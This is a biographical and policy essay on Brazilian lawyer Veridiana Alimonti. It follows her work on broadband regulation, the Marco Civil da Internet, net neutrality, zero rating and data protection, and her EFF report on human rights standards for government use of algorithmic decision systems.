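# Veridiana Alimonti: a career in Brazilian internet policy and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

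## Legal training and telecommunications work at Idec, 2009 to 2015

Veridiana Alimonti is a Brazilian lawyer who works on telecommunications, internet policy and human rights. She is Associate Director for Latin American Policy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, and coordinates its work with local groups and activists in Latin America. Before that, she spent about five years as a lawyer for a Brazilian consumer organisation. Brazil made its main internet laws during her career, including the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on users' rights and providers' duties. Her career offers a view of how people outside government and the companies took part in making those rules.

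### Training and posts

Alimonti earned a law degree, a master's in economic law and a doctorate in human rights at the University of São Paulo, according to her EFF staff page, *Veridiana Alimonti*. Her master's project, on the regulation of communications in Brazil, overlapped with her job. She had begun the project by 2010, according to CGI.br's *Veridiana Alimonti*, a profile from that year from her candidacy for the country's internet committee, and she was still a master's student in April 2012. The doctorate came much later, and PrivSec Global's *Veridiana Alimonti*, a speaker biography for a December 2021 conference, describes her as a doctoral researcher.

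EFF dates her involvement in the field to 2009. She worked at the Brazilian Institute for Consumer Defence (Idec) from 2010 to 2015, according to the introduction to a 2019 interview with her, Idec's *Marco Civil da Internet faz cinco anos*. While there, she also represented civil society on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) from 2010 to 2013 and sat on the users' defence committee at Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, from 2011 to 2015, according to an earlier biography, Necessary and Proportionate's *Veridiana Alimonti*. In 2017 she was a study visitor at the Council of Europe's data protection unit. By February 2018 she sat on the governing council of Intervozes, a collective that campaigns for the right to communication, according to its *Marco Civil da Internet* (2018).

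Idec was founded in 1987. It takes no money from companies or political parties and is funded mainly by its members, who numbered 11,500 when Alimonti (2014) described it to the Senate in *Avaliação do Plano Nacional de Banda Larga (PNBL)*. Unlike most campaigners, Idec can bring a "public civil action" on behalf of consumers in general, because Brazilian law allows this for associations that have existed for at least a year and have consumer protection among their purposes. Idec's *Ação civil pública* (2012), the opening petition in one such suit, sets out the legal basis. In 2010, according to CGI.br, Idec had more telecommunications cases in court than any other organisation.

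Congress created Anatel, a federal agency, through the General Telecommunications Law of 1997. Anatel holds public consultations before it adopts rules, and Idec filed comments in the ones on broadband quality. Idec could also try to influence the agency through the users' committee or by suing it.

CGI.br has members from government, business, academia and civil society, and it does not regulate the operators. But its administrative arm, NIC.br, made its own measurements of connection quality, and Alimonti said that Anatel's later quality rules drew on NIC.br's criteria.

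The 2010 candidate profile is mostly about Idec. It describes the comments on the draft Marco Civil, the work on e-commerce guidelines and the campaign to reform copyright law as the organisation's work. It describes Alimonti herself as Idec's telecommunications lawyer and an active participant in its initiatives on internet governance and on public participation in regulation.

### The argument for a public regime

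Idec wanted the state to treat broadband as an essential service and place it under the public regime. Brazil's General Telecommunications Law assigns each kind of service to a public regime, a private regime, or both. A company in the public regime holds a concession and must offer the service to everyone, regardless of where they live or what they earn. It may not interrupt the service without good reason, and the state controls its prices. When the concession ends, the assets needed for the service, known as "reversible assets", pass to the federal government. A company in the private regime needs only an authorisation, has fewer duties and operates mostly under market conditions. In 2012, broadband was in the private regime and, as the consumer association Proteste pointed out, fixed-line telephony was the only service in the public one.

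Alimonti argued for the change in Idec's *Política de banda larga para o Brasil* (2011), the slides for her presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, and at more length in an interview of April 2012 for Intervozes' *Caminhos para a universalização da internet banda larga*, a book on broadband policy. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Broadband is essential. Free expression, education and access to information now depend on it, and so do ordinary tasks such as filing a tax return.
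2. Companies build, maintain and expand networks where there are customers to pay for them. In a country as large and unequal as Brazil, that leaves many people out.
3. The General Telecommunications Law does not let the government leave a service to the private regime alone if the service is essential and subject to duties of universal coverage.
4. Therefore broadband, fixed and mobile, should be in the public regime.

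People disagreed about the law and about who would end up controlling the networks, but hardly anyone disputed that broadband mattered this much. Cezar Alvarez, then executive secretary of the Ministry of Communications, told Intervozes that it was increasingly indispensable and had to be a matter of public policy.

The operators had a reasonable legal point. Eduardo Levy, who spoke in the same book for their association, SindiTelebrasil, said that a service belongs in the public regime when the federal government intends to guarantee its existence, continuity and universal coverage. Being essential could not be the test, he argued, because all telecommunications services of collective interest are essential. The provision that Idec quoted to the deputies seems to leave room for this reading, since it covers services that are essential and also carry duties of universal coverage, and broadband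 carried none. If Levy was right, the law allowed the government to move broadband into the public regime but did not require it to, and the case for the move has to rest on the claim about where companies will and won't invest.

Levy also denied that the regime determines quality or coverage. Fixed broadband connections had more than doubled in four years, to 18.7 million in April 2012, all under the private regime. In Europe, he said, governments pay a private company to fill gaps in coverage, and the company keeps the equipment. He added that because one network now carries both telephone calls and data, it makes little sense to apply two legal regimes to the same cables, especially if some of them must one day go to the state.

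Alvarez objected that a concession requires an auction. The winner would have to create a new company, pay for the licence, then build a network or rent space on one, all to sell at a controlled price in cities where dozens of providers already competed. He predicted nobody would bid. He thought the argument over regimes was no longer productive, though he admitted he did not know the solution either.

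In an interview about two weeks before his, Alimonti had already described a transition that would avoid the empty auction. The state would convert the existing operators' authorisations into new ones with public duties, as it had just done with pay television, and the length of each concession would reflect what the company had already invested. She conceded that this would take hard negotiation, and that cable companies without a telephone concession were a difficult case. It is unclear whether the operators would have accepted conversion or fought it in court.

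Her interviewer pointed out that fixed telephony, in the public regime, was expensive, while competition was making mobile telephony, in the private regime, cheaper. This was probably the most awkward fact for Idec's position. Alimonti agreed that fixed telephony had not reached everyone it should have. She blamed the regulator, Anatel, which had let the basic subscription rise well above inflation after privatisation, to nearly 40 reais a month. Anatel had the legal power to hold prices down but had not used it. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also weakens the model's promise for broadband, which the same regulator would have overseen.

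The government's National Broadband Plan (PNBL) of May 2010 used the term "massification" and avoided "universalisation", which in Brazilian law implies the public regime. Under the plan, the government revived the state company Telebras to sell network capacity wholesale, which Alimonti welcomed, and negotiated with the telephone companies to offer a cheap retail plan of one megabit per second for 35 reais a month. She objected that the government had bargained for prices and coverage it could have imposed under the public regime, and had made concessions on fixed-telephone targets to get them. The cheap plans also had low data limits. From July 2013, the limit on the fixed version from Oi, one of the largest operators, was one gigabyte a month. Companies often sold the plan only with a telephone line, which almost doubled the price.

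In November 2014 she presented the plan's results to the Senate. Anatel data that she cited from Reuters showed that the plan accounted for 1.84 million of 23.22 million fixed broadband connections, or 7.9 per cent. The target was 40 million households with fixed broadband by the end of that year, and the 2013 household survey indicated that about 27.6 million had internet access. These figures are strong evidence against the plan, but only indirect evidence for the public regime, since nobody had tried it on broadband.

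In 2012 Alimonti had wanted all fixed and mobile broadband in the public regime. In 2014, when broadband was still in the private regime, she instead presented the position of a coalition, Campanha Banda Larga, which had already asked for a mixed regime in 2011 and now spelled one out. The large trunk networks would be in the public regime, the "last mile" to the customer's home would stay in the private regime, and different companies would run the two. The coalition also promised to protect the concession holders' finances and asked for subsidies for poor users. This version partly answers Alvarez, because a small provider in a crowded city would need no concession. The first of the Senate's own proposals for the plan, as Idec later listed them in another presentation, was to put broadband in the public regime.

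Idec and the operators were closer on funding than their arguments about regimes suggest. Levy accepted that the poorest regions needed public funds. Alimonti said in the 2019 interview that Idec did not want companies to invest where they would make a loss, and that the state should pay to bring the service to places of no commercial interest. They disagreed about the conditions for receiving public money. A telecommunications levy had raised 14.2 billion reais for universal service between 2001 and 2012, and a bill in Congress would have allowed companies in the private regime to use it. SindiTelebrasil supported the bill. Alimonti told the Senate that it was very problematic because the companies would get the money without the duties of the public regime.

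### The broadband speed lawsuit

A 2009 Idec study of mobile broadband, which Alimonti cited to the Chamber of Deputies in August 2011, found that Claro, Oi, Tim and Vivo all had contract clauses releasing them from any duty to deliver the speed they sold. In 2010 Idec brought a public civil action against companies that delivered lower speeds than they advertised, and named Anatel as a defendant too. An early ruling in Idec's favor required the companies to state in their advertisements that they did not deliver the contracted speed. The CGI.br profile attributes the case to Idec and does not name Alimonti as its lawyer.

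The order had a modest effect. Alimonti said in 2012 that the companies had begun to mention that speeds could vary, but only in tiny print far from the offer. Their contracts still guaranteed only 10 per cent of the advertised speed. Even that guarantee excluded "external factors", which for some companies included the number of people online at the same time. She thought this absurd, since a company decides how many customers to sign up for a given network. Neither the profile nor her interview mentions a final judgment.

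In October 2011 Anatel approved binding quality standards for fixed and mobile broadband, with penalties for companies that missed them. According to the news report *Velocidade que antes era em média 10%, deve ser 80%*, companies had to deliver at least 20 per cent of the contracted speed at any moment, rising in stages to 40 per cent, and a monthly average that rose to 80 per cent. Alimonti credited public pressure for the approval, which the companies had resisted. Oi asked Anatel to annul several articles of the regulation, and in January 2012 Idec and the broadband campaign mobilised against the request.

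A month later Idec went to court again, over who would do the measuring. One candidate was an association of the operators themselves. Two other Idec lawyers signed that petition. The job went to the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers rather than NIC.br. Alimonti noted with some annoyance that PricewaterhouseCoopers had argued during the consultation that the standards should not be binding. In the measurements published in June 2014, fixed connections generally met the speed targets but often failed on lost data, delays or availability. On mobile networks, at least one operator missed a speed target in all but three of the states measured.

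The question behind the 2010 suit eventually reached the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, through a different case, which prosecutors in the state of Santa Catarina had brought against the operator Net. In *Recurso Especial nº 1.540.566* (2018), the judges held unanimously that an advertisement is misleading if it omits the guaranteed minimum speed. They did not hold Net to its advertised maximum speed, because the advertisements had warned that speed was "subject to variations" and, in the court's view, an average customer could not expect the maximum at all times. The remedy was a right to cancel without a penalty. The warning, which was much like the one companies had adopted after Idec's lawsuit, thus limited what customers could claim.

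## The Marco Civil and data protection, 2010 to 2018

### From a cybercrime bill to a bill of rights

The Marco Civil began as a reaction to a bill on computer crime. In 2007 Congress was debating the "Azeredo bill", which critics nicknamed the "digital AI-5" after a notorious decree of the military dictatorship. They wanted Brazil to establish internet users' civil rights before legislating on computer crime. In an article carried by IHU (2014), Alimonti also argued that the law should first guarantee users' rights and set the duties of companies and public authorities, rather than make common online behaviour a crime.

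In October 2009 the Ministry of Justice published some general principles and invited comments online. It worked with legal academics from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, including Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza and Ronaldo Lemos, and drew on ten principles for the internet that CGI.br had adopted that year. The ministry received more than 800 comments, wrote a draft bill and put that out for comment too. This second round ended in May 2010 with about 1,200 comments according to Intervozes, or more than 2,000 according to *Marco Civil da Internet: seis meses depois, em que pé que estamos?*, by the free-expression group ARTIGO 19. The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in August 2011, where the deputy responsible for it, Alessandro Molon, revised the text after more hearings and another online consultation.

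Alimonti joined Idec in the year the second round closed. Her colleague Guilherme Varella spoke for Idec before the Chamber's special committee on the bill in April 2012. Alimonti and Sérgio Amadeu, both civil society members of CGI.br, later explained and defended the bill at a São Paulo event against media monopolies, according to Democracia Socialista's *1º grande ato contra o monopólio da mídia acontece hoje em SP*. She spoke for Idec in the Senate on 28 August 2013.

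### The Senate hearing of August 2013

The Senate's science and technology committee decided to start discussing the bill while it was still in the Chamber, which by Souza's count had put off the vote eight or nine times. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 30ª Reunião, Extraordinária* (2013), shows that Souza, Molon, the head of NIC.br and representatives of the broadcasters and internet companies all supported the bill. Two of the speakers regretted that the telephone companies, whose turn came a week later, were not there to answer.

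Alimonti asked the senators to keep Article 9, the net neutrality rule, word for word as it stood in Molon's text of November 2012. It required anyone carrying data to treat all of it alike, whatever its content, origin, destination, service, device or application. A decree could allow exceptions, but only for technical needs or emergency services. The telecommunications companies wanted to be able to distinguish between services, and she thought the word "service" mattered a great deal. Customers at the time bought a speed, such as 1 or 10 megabits per second, and could use it for anything. If companies could distinguish by service, they could sell cheap plans for e-mail and social networks alone. People on those plans would be unable to read scientific papers, bank online or send questions to a Senate hearing, as members of the public were doing that morning. In her view, they would have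 access to something other than the internet.

She also opposed a proposal for the law to authorise data caps. She argued that the Marco Civil was a charter of principles and should not endorse business models, which change faster than Congress can legislate. She also considered data caps abusive, citing a mobile operator that slowed the connection to 64 kilobits per second, close to dial-up speed, once a customer reached the cap. Operators generally advertised such connections as unlimited.

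On privacy, she borrowed a comparison from Demi Getschko, the head of NIC.br. A taxi driver has to know where his passenger is going, but not what she eats at the restaurant. Likewise, an access provider should record when a customer connects and from which IP number, but not which sites the customer visits. A site could record what people did on it. Alimonti's reason for the difference was that a site knows what visitors do there, while an access provider can map everything a customer does online, and the telecommunications companies wanted to sell that information. The distinction works less well for a company whose advertising follows people from site to site.

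Her last request was to keep the rule on liability for users' posts, which was then Article 15 of the bill, but remove its exception for copyright. She said the exception belonged in copyright law.

The telecommunications companies replied on 3 September, arguing that the bill would hold back digital inclusion and favour some users at the expense of many, according to an opposing letter that Banda Larga é um direito seu! (2013) published. Alimonti had already accepted that people on cheap plans might use only e-mail and social networks, but she denied that this was a reason to sell them nothing else.

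### The law and the decree

According to Intervozes, two events helped the bill advance. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications, and the bill then got a faster procedure in Congress. Globo, Brazil's largest media group, also decided that its business depended on net neutrality. Negotiators agreed with Globo to leave copyright takedowns to a separate law. *Senado aprova Marco Civil da Internet e texto segue para sanção presidencial* reported that the Senate approved the bill unanimously and without changes on 22 April 2014. Rousseff signed it the next day.

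Congress kept most of what Alimonti had defended. The word "service" is still in Article 9, which does not authorise data caps. Providers still may not block, monitor, filter or analyse the content of data packets, although Congress dropped a fifth verb, *fiscalizar* (to inspect). The copyright exception stayed, as Globo wanted. Alimonti's contribution to this result is hard to measure because many organisations were asking for the same things. A coalition had written to legislators on 7 August 2013 to ask for the original text, in a letter published by Idec (2013). Brazil's main scientific society sent deputies a similar letter opposing data caps and the changes to Article 9, according to Nazário (2013), a report on the hearing.

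The victory on data caps was also limited, because Anatel's Resolution 614 of 2013 already allowed operators to set caps, so they did not need the law to authorize them.

Decree No. 8,771 of May 2016, which followed four more consultations, settled the exceptions to net neutrality. Operators may treat data differently to deal with security problems, such as spam and denial-of-service attacks, to manage exceptional congestion, or to give priority to emergency services. Alimonti had left Idec by the time the decree was issued.

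In 2019 Idec interviewed her about what the law had achieved in its first five years. She named four protections for consumers: access, net neutrality, privacy and free expression. Article 4 makes access for everyone an aim of internet policy, and Article 7 recognises access as essential to citizenship. Her argument for the public regime had started from this point, which was now law. She said the articles had helped in opposing a bill to change the General Telecommunications Law, but they did not move broadband into the public regime. In 2018 fixed telephony was still the only service in that regime, and about half the population was online.

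### Liability for users' posts

The protection for free expression is mainly in Article 19 (misprinted as "Article 10" in the Idec interview). An online service is liable for damage caused by a user's post only if a court orders it to remove the post and it fails to do so in time. The order must identify the exact material. As an example of why this matters, Getschko had told the senators that a court once took a whole video site offline because of one video of an actress on a beach, which also removed access to videos that several governments were using to fight dengue fever.

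Alimonti argued in 2019 that a platform that had to decide for itself whether a post was lawful would tend to remove it to be safe. Suppose a restaurant owner complains about a bad review, and the platform becomes liable if it leaves the review up. The platform loses almost nothing by deleting one review, so it will probably do so to avoid a lawsuit, even if the review is true.

She had given the Senate a different reason when a member of the public, Patrícia Cirillo, asked why a private notice should not be enough. Alimonti answered that a provider cannot weigh the interests at stake as a judge can and may not know the law. For instance, a video may contain protected music and still fall under an exception in copyright law. A court hears both sides and has no business interest in the outcome. The argument from incentives seems stronger, since even a platform with good lawyers could have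 more to lose by keeping a post than by deleting it.

One objection to the rule is that someone defamed or humiliated by a post has to go to court while the post stays up. Alimonti replied that faster procedures were available. Under Article 19, small claims courts can hear cases about honour and reputation, and a judge can order removal before the final decision. The group ARTIGO 19 supported the rule but worried about these procedures. Small claims cases often end in settlements, and the group feared that people would agree to take down lawful material. A user also could not appeal against an early removal order until the case ended.

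Congress chose notice and takedown for private sexual images. Article 21 can make a service liable if it ignores a notice from the person shown. This seems sensible, since such images spread quickly and are usually easy to recognise. But ARTIGO 19 described the case of a woman known as Fran, whose video circulated so widely that nobody could identify every copy for removal.

Article 19 removes one reason for platforms to delete lawful posts, but they have others and can still delete posts of their own accord. In the law's first six months, Facebook removed a news page's post about federal deputies who had spent public money on a pornographic television channel. The page soon published it again.

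By 2019 Alimonti was more worried about new bills that would make platforms remove false news within 24 hours of a notice. She called this reckless, above all during elections, when the people who complain have political interests. She also saw a big difference between exaggerated stories and entirely false ones, and did not want platforms to have more power to decide which was which. Article 19 already faced a constitutional challenge, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held it partly unconstitutional.

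### Net neutrality and zero rating

The interview also covered zero rating, which she considered the main challenge to net neutrality. Suppose a customer has a monthly allowance of 1,000 megabytes, and one messaging app doesn't count toward it. If the customer uses 20 megabytes a day on that app and 50 on everything else, the allowance lasts 20 days. Without the exemption, it would run out on the fifteenth day.

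For the last ten days of the month she can still send messages. But unless she buys more data, she cannot use a rival messaging app or open a link from a friend to a news story or a job application. Some operators slow the connection instead of cutting it off. At 64 kilobits per second, a two-megabyte page would take more than four minutes to load.

With zero rating, the customer in this example gets more than five extra days of full internet and keeps her messages until the end of the month, on the same plan and at the same price. Alimonti accepted that many consumers like zero rating, but argued that the real problem is the allowance, because nobody would need the exemption if the allowance were large. She also thought that combining a small allowance with exempt apps steers people towards a few platforms, usually Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, at the expense of the rest of the internet.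 This is plausible, but she gave no evidence that operators would offer larger allowances if they could not exempt apps. If they didn't, a ban would leave this customer worse off.

Alimonti argued that operators were plainly discriminating between data under the law, because only the exempt apps worked once the allowance ran out. This was true of some of the offers that Intervozes (2018) described in a complaint to federal prosecutors, but not all. TIM gave customers 50 megabytes a day for WhatsApp, excluding calls, even after the main allowance ended. Claro exempted Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, but stated that they too would stop when the allowance ran out. Claro treated the apps differently only when counting data, so her argument would have to cover prices as well as access to apply to its offer.

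Lawyers disagree about whether Article 9 covers prices. Pereira Neto, Lemos and colleagues (2019), in *A compatibilidade da prática de zero-rating com a previsão de neutralidade*, read it as a rule about the equal treatment of data packets as they travel through the network, and regard zero rating as compatible with it. Lemos had worked on the Marco Civil with the ministry, so even people who helped to make the law did not all share Alimonti's reading. She relied on Article 10 of the 2016 decree, under which commercial offers and charging models must preserve a single, open, plural and diverse internet. This supports her reading because it expressly covers charging, but the wording is broad and does not mention zero rating. She said some operators had dropped the practice after the decree, but most of it continued.

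Her position is also slightly at odds with her statement to the Senate in 2013 that the Marco Civil should not go into particular business models. An operator could use the same argument to defend zero rating. She would presumably reply that the law can avoid addressing business models in general and still prohibit one that breaks its principles.

The competition authority, Cade, also examined zero rating and found no problem. Alimonti called its analysis "very superficial", though she did not explain why, and suggested that civil society could bring the matter back to it. In a complaint of April 2018, Intervozes had asked Cade, Anatel and the national consumer secretariat to act, arguing that TIM's offer was anti-competitive because similar messaging apps did not get the same benefit. Cade treated zero rating as a question of competition, but an offer could leave competition intact and still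 breach the duty to treat data alike. Direitos na Rede was still campaigning against both zero rating and data caps in *Acesse os fatos* (2023).

### Privacy and the LGPD

Alimonti had been asking for a data protection law since at least October 2012, when she spoke at a privacy seminar in São Paulo. Brazil had neither a general law on personal data nor an authority to enforce one, and the Marco Civil was still a bill. *Economia Digital e Privacidade* (Alimonti, 2012), her slides for the seminar, cited a June 2011 Idec study of the contracts of four large providers (Net, Oi, Telefônica/Vivo and GVT). Idec found contracts that contradicted the companies' own privacy policies, obliged customers to hand over data, or let the company pass it to commercial partners. Some companies also disclaimed responsibility for handling the data properly.

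She asked whether consumers knew that companies used their data for behavioural advertising, whether they had really consented, and who was supposed to supervise this when there was no authority. She started from the view that personal data belong to the consumer, who should be able to see and block any profile a company builds.

The Marco Civil requires online services to get express consent before processing personal data or sharing them with others, and allows them to use the data only for purposes that justify collecting them. The 2016 decree added security standards for stored data. But the law does not cover data collected by shops and other physical businesses. Alimonti said in 2019 that Congress had left this out because a separate data protection bill was already under public consultation. The coalition letter of August 2013 had likewise asked legislators to leave some privacy safeguards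 to that bill. Until it passed, Brazil had only a patchwork of laws for particular sectors, as Cetic.br's *Privacidade e dados pessoais* (2019) describes.

Her study visit to the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, came the year before Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD. She was on Intervozes' governing council in early 2018, but the collective's texts on the Marco Civil from that year carry other people's names. Marina Pita researched and wrote the February study on internet access, and Marcos Urupá represented Intervozes in the net neutrality complaint. Senado Federal (2014) lists Beatriz Barbosa as the speaker for Intervozes at a 2014 Senate hearing on the Marco Civil.

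The LGPD became law on 14 August 2018. It amended the Marco Civil and covers the processing of personal data by individuals, companies and public bodies, online or offline (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018). Its offline coverage closed the gap for physical businesses. People can ask an organisation to explain how it uses their data, and to correct or delete it. Brasil de Fato credits civil society with helping to keep users' rights in the debate, but does not single out Alimonti.

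Alimonti's personal role in the LGPD appears to have been modest. As Idec's lawyer, she argued publicly for a data protection law in 2012 and 2013, and told the Senate that it should let people have their data deleted when they leave a service and stop companies from reusing data for new purposes without telling them. There is no sign that she drafted the LGPD or negotiated its text.

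## Surveillance and government use of AI: work at EFF, 2018 to 2024

### The job at EFF

Alimonti probably joined EFF around 2018, after her study visit to the Council of Europe, though EFF does not give a date. Her earlier title was Latin American Senior Policy Analyst, according to Necessary and Proportionate. By December 2021 she was Associate Director for Latin American Policy. The promotion may have been recent, since her PrivSec Global biography combined the two titles as "Associate Director for Latin American Policy Analyst".

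At Idec, Alimonti worked for an organization that could sue companies under Brazilian law. At EFF, she coordinates with local groups that work under different laws in each country, so a common argument has to rest on something the countries share, such as a human rights treaty.

At the December 2021 conference, she spoke against a draft Council of Europe treaty on police surveillance, in a session whose title called it a "pernicious influence" on Latin American privacy law. The treaty, a second protocol to the Council's cybercrime convention, lets police ask a company in another country directly for a subscriber's details. Several Latin American countries belong to the convention, so the protocol could affect their privacy laws. The Council opened the protocol for signature in May 2022.

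EFF has done other work on surveillance in the region on which her name does not appear. According to its review of 2024, EFF gave interviews and written comments to the Inter-American Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, who was studying governments' use of digital surveillance. The review also covered a unit that Argentina created that July to predict crimes by applying machine learning to past crime data. Argentine groups went to court to get information about the unit.

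### The 2024 report and the Inter-American system

Latin American governments increasingly use software to help decide who gets social assistance, which defendants pose a risk and where crime is likely. In *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations*, Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara (2024) work out what human rights treaties require of a government that does this. Rafaela Cavalcanti de Alcântara worked on the report as a consultant, and the title page does not show who wrote which chapters.

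Their two main concerns were that governments often adopt these systems in secret, with little public participation, and without the institutions needed to protect people's rights. In Colombia, for example, people who want social assistance must first let a system called Sisbén classify how poor and vulnerable they are. Brazil has Córtex, a surveillance system that cross-references many state databases with poor controls, according to EFF's announcement of the report.

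The definitions are broad. An "AI/ADM system" (ADM stands for automated decision-making) is any algorithm a computer runs as part of making a decision, whether or not it uses machine learning. A "rights-affecting determination" is a prediction, classification, recommendation or decision that may affect someone's human rights. The state includes the courts, the legislature, every level of government and any private company that acts for a public body. The examples range from predictive policing to a public school that has to use a language model to write lesson plans. The breadth makes sense because a simple points formula can deny someone a benefit just as a complicated model can.

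The two treaties are the American Convention on Human Rights and the Protocol of San Salvador, which covers economic, social and cultural rights. Most Latin American states have joined both. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights publishes reports on how states should respect these rights, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decides cases and issues advisory opinions. A state that loses a case must carry out the measures the Court orders. The Court's reading of the Convention is also authoritative for other member states, and national courts have to review domestic laws that conflict with it.

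Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara collected passages from the rulings and reports, summarised the standard for each right, and then drew implications for AI. For instance, due process means that people can understand and challenge a decision about them. The two writers argue that a government must therefore be able to give a clear reason for any decision it makes with an algorithm. These implications are their own interpretation. A government that rejected one would not be disobeying a judgment, but it would have to explain how else it meant to respect the right.

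They apply the method to trade secrets in more detail. A vendor may refuse to show its source code because it is secret and valuable. In *Palamara-Iribarne v. Chile* (2005), the Court held that the Convention's right to property protects a person's intellectual works, so a vendor might try to claim a human right. They answer that the Convention defines a person as a human being. The UN's committee on economic, social and cultural rights, interpreting a clause that the Protocol of San Salvador nearly copies, has also said that corporations' intellectual property is not a human right. This is a good answer to a company, but a programmer is a human being and does have an interest in the code. They accept that programmers deserve payment for their work, but argue that this interest cannot stop people from understanding a decision about their rights.

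### The test for limiting a right

In their view, any AI/ADM system of this kind restricts or could restrict someone's rights, so the government must pass the test that the Inter-American system applies to every such restriction.

First, the restriction needs a basis in law, and the government must identify which rights it limits and whose. Second, it needs a legitimate aim, meaning one that is necessary in a democratic society. Third, it must be adequate, necessary and proportionate. A system is adequate if it can achieve the aim. It is necessary if no option less harmful to rights would achieve the aim. For example, software that detects welfare fraud is not necessary if asking applicants for one more document would prevent as much fraud. A system is proportionate if the rights it strengthens justify the remaining harm to the rights it limits.

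### Duties before and after adoption

The final chapter, which EFF also published online, turns this test into a procedure. It starts from the state's existing duties to prevent, investigate, punish and remedy human rights violations, and two principles follow from these duties. The first is that the state, as guarantor of rights, remains responsible for a decision whether or not software helped to make it. The second is that people, as holders of rights, can demand them and take part in public decisions that affect them.

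The government's first duty of transparency is to tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them. It should also publish a list of its systems, with the purpose, vendor, cost, legal basis, types of data and performance of each, and explain how to challenge a result. Contracts should be public by default. Experts need to know how a model turns data into a result and how its developers built it, which mostly requires releasing documents. Explaining in ordinary language why the model gave a particular result is harder. Under the paper's proposals, governments could adopt only models that people can interpret or that developers have designed to be explainable.

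Taken literally, this probably rules out large language models for most decisions about rights, since nobody can fully explain their answers. It could also mean choosing a clearer model over a more accurate one. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara accept the restriction because the state has to show that its decision was not arbitrary, which it cannot do without knowing the reason.

The procedure itself begins before anyone chooses a product. A public body has to state the problem and find out whether it knows enough about it, and whether it has enough suitable data to run a system. If so, it carries out a human rights impact assessment, a documented study with outside experts and the people affected. A consultation that only justifies a decision already made does not count. The assessment has four main questions:

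1. Is an AI/ADM system suitable for the task? It is not if the decision depends on human judgement and patterns in past data would not help, or if nobody can measure the goal.
2. Is the technology reliable? Vendors must provide evidence, and independent experts should be able to examine the source code and anonymised data. In New York City, a program for DNA analysis had a bug that could have implicated innocent people, and it came to light only after a court let a defence team examine the software.
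3. Will it work in the place where the government wants to use it? This includes the effects on groups that have faced discrimination, and "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine because they think it is objective.
4. Is this use adequate, necessary and proportionate?

If the answers are favourable, the public body designs the project. It decides exactly what the system may do, publishes rules for the staff who use it, and trains them in basic statistics and the system's limits. It also sets a budget and chooses measures of success, with separate figures for groups such as women, ethnic minorities and disabled people. It then runs a small pilot and compares it with a setting that does not use the system. It should publish the comparison so that outsiders can comment.

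Once the system is in full use, an independent authority supervises it, and people can complain, obtain a human review or go to court. Audits and new impact assessments follow at intervals. The last question in each assessment is whether the state should keep using the system and, if so, what it should change. Five principles apply throughout: participation, access to information, equality, privacy and due process.

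The chapter has no lighter version of this demanding procedure for simple tools. As written, it would require a small town that sorts benefit applications with a spreadsheet formula to carry out an impact assessment, an audit and a pilot. The procedure also depends on independent authorities, which a government may lack or abolish. In 2024 Mexico's government moved to close INAI, the body that oversaw access to information and data protection, while expanding its digital services.

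### When a government should not go ahead

The conditions for stopping are spread across the chapter. Put together, a government should not adopt a system, or should look for another approach, if:

- it lacks sound information about the problem or suitable data;
- the decision mainly requires human or legal reasoning;
- its only purpose is to cut costs;
- the vendor cannot give sufficient guarantees of performance and security, or the system has a record of human rights violations;
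- the system falls disproportionately on vulnerable people or reproduces discrimination;
- something less harmful would achieve the same aim, or the harm outweighs the benefit;
- the design cannot deal sufficiently with the risks to affected groups;
- officials cannot explain or justify the results to the public.

Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara think discrimination is reason enough for governments to reject facial recognition and predictive policing. They think other systems need a separate assessment.

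### Scoring families for risk of child abuse

One of their examples is software that scores families for risk of child abuse, though the final chapter does not work through it. Governments in countries such as Mexico, Chile and Argentina have used related systems to try to predict school dropout, violations of children's rights or teenage pregnancy.

Suppose a city's child protection office wants software to rank 10,000 families to decide whom to visit first. Serious abuse is happening in 100 of them. The software flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495 families. So serious abuse is happening in only about one in seven of the flagged families.

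The first difficulty is that the office has records of which families somebody reported, and perhaps which ones used public services, but not of abuse itself. Poor families tend to deal with the state more often, so the software may partly measure poverty. If an audit finds this and nobody can correct it, the city should stop using the software.

If the software passes the audit, the answer depends on what happens to a flagged family. Protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim, but the city must also consider whether it could protect them equally well by hiring more social workers, without scoring anyone. If it could not, and a flag only means an earlier visit from someone who can offer help, the harm to the 495 families is limited and the use might be proportionate. Treating a flag as grounds for removing a child would almost certainly fail the test, because removal requires human judgement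 about the particular family and most flagged families would face it by mistake.

Even for early visits, a family should know that it has a score, be able to find out why, and have a person review it. The city would try the software in one district, compare the results with those of a district without it, and publish them. It would also have to check whether social workers were simply following the score.

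The framework is less helpful about the 20 families that the software misses. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara discuss due process and private life when the state may separate a child from the family, but they do not cover children's rights in depth. An official weighing a child's safety against a family's privacy would therefore need other guidance too.

### The case for efficiency

Governments promote AI partly as a way to make public services better and more efficient. Costa Rica's AI strategy of October 2024 promised to improve decisions, automate bureaucratic tasks and tailor services to each person. Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 also proposed personalised services, along with links between government databases, early detection of neurodegenerative disease and a "predict and protect" system that would assess students' progress through school or university.

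EFF accepted that such projects may have benefits, but pointed out that "efficiency" has often meant budget cuts or less access to services. People with unusual circumstances are the most likely to have trouble with an automated system, and those who most need public services often have the least access to technology. One example is Brazil's Emergency Aid, a cash benefit during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Clarice Tavares of the research centre InternetLab, in comments EFF published alongside the report, the state automatically refused some people because of inconsistencies in their records, and they had no human decision-maker or administrative procedure to turn to.

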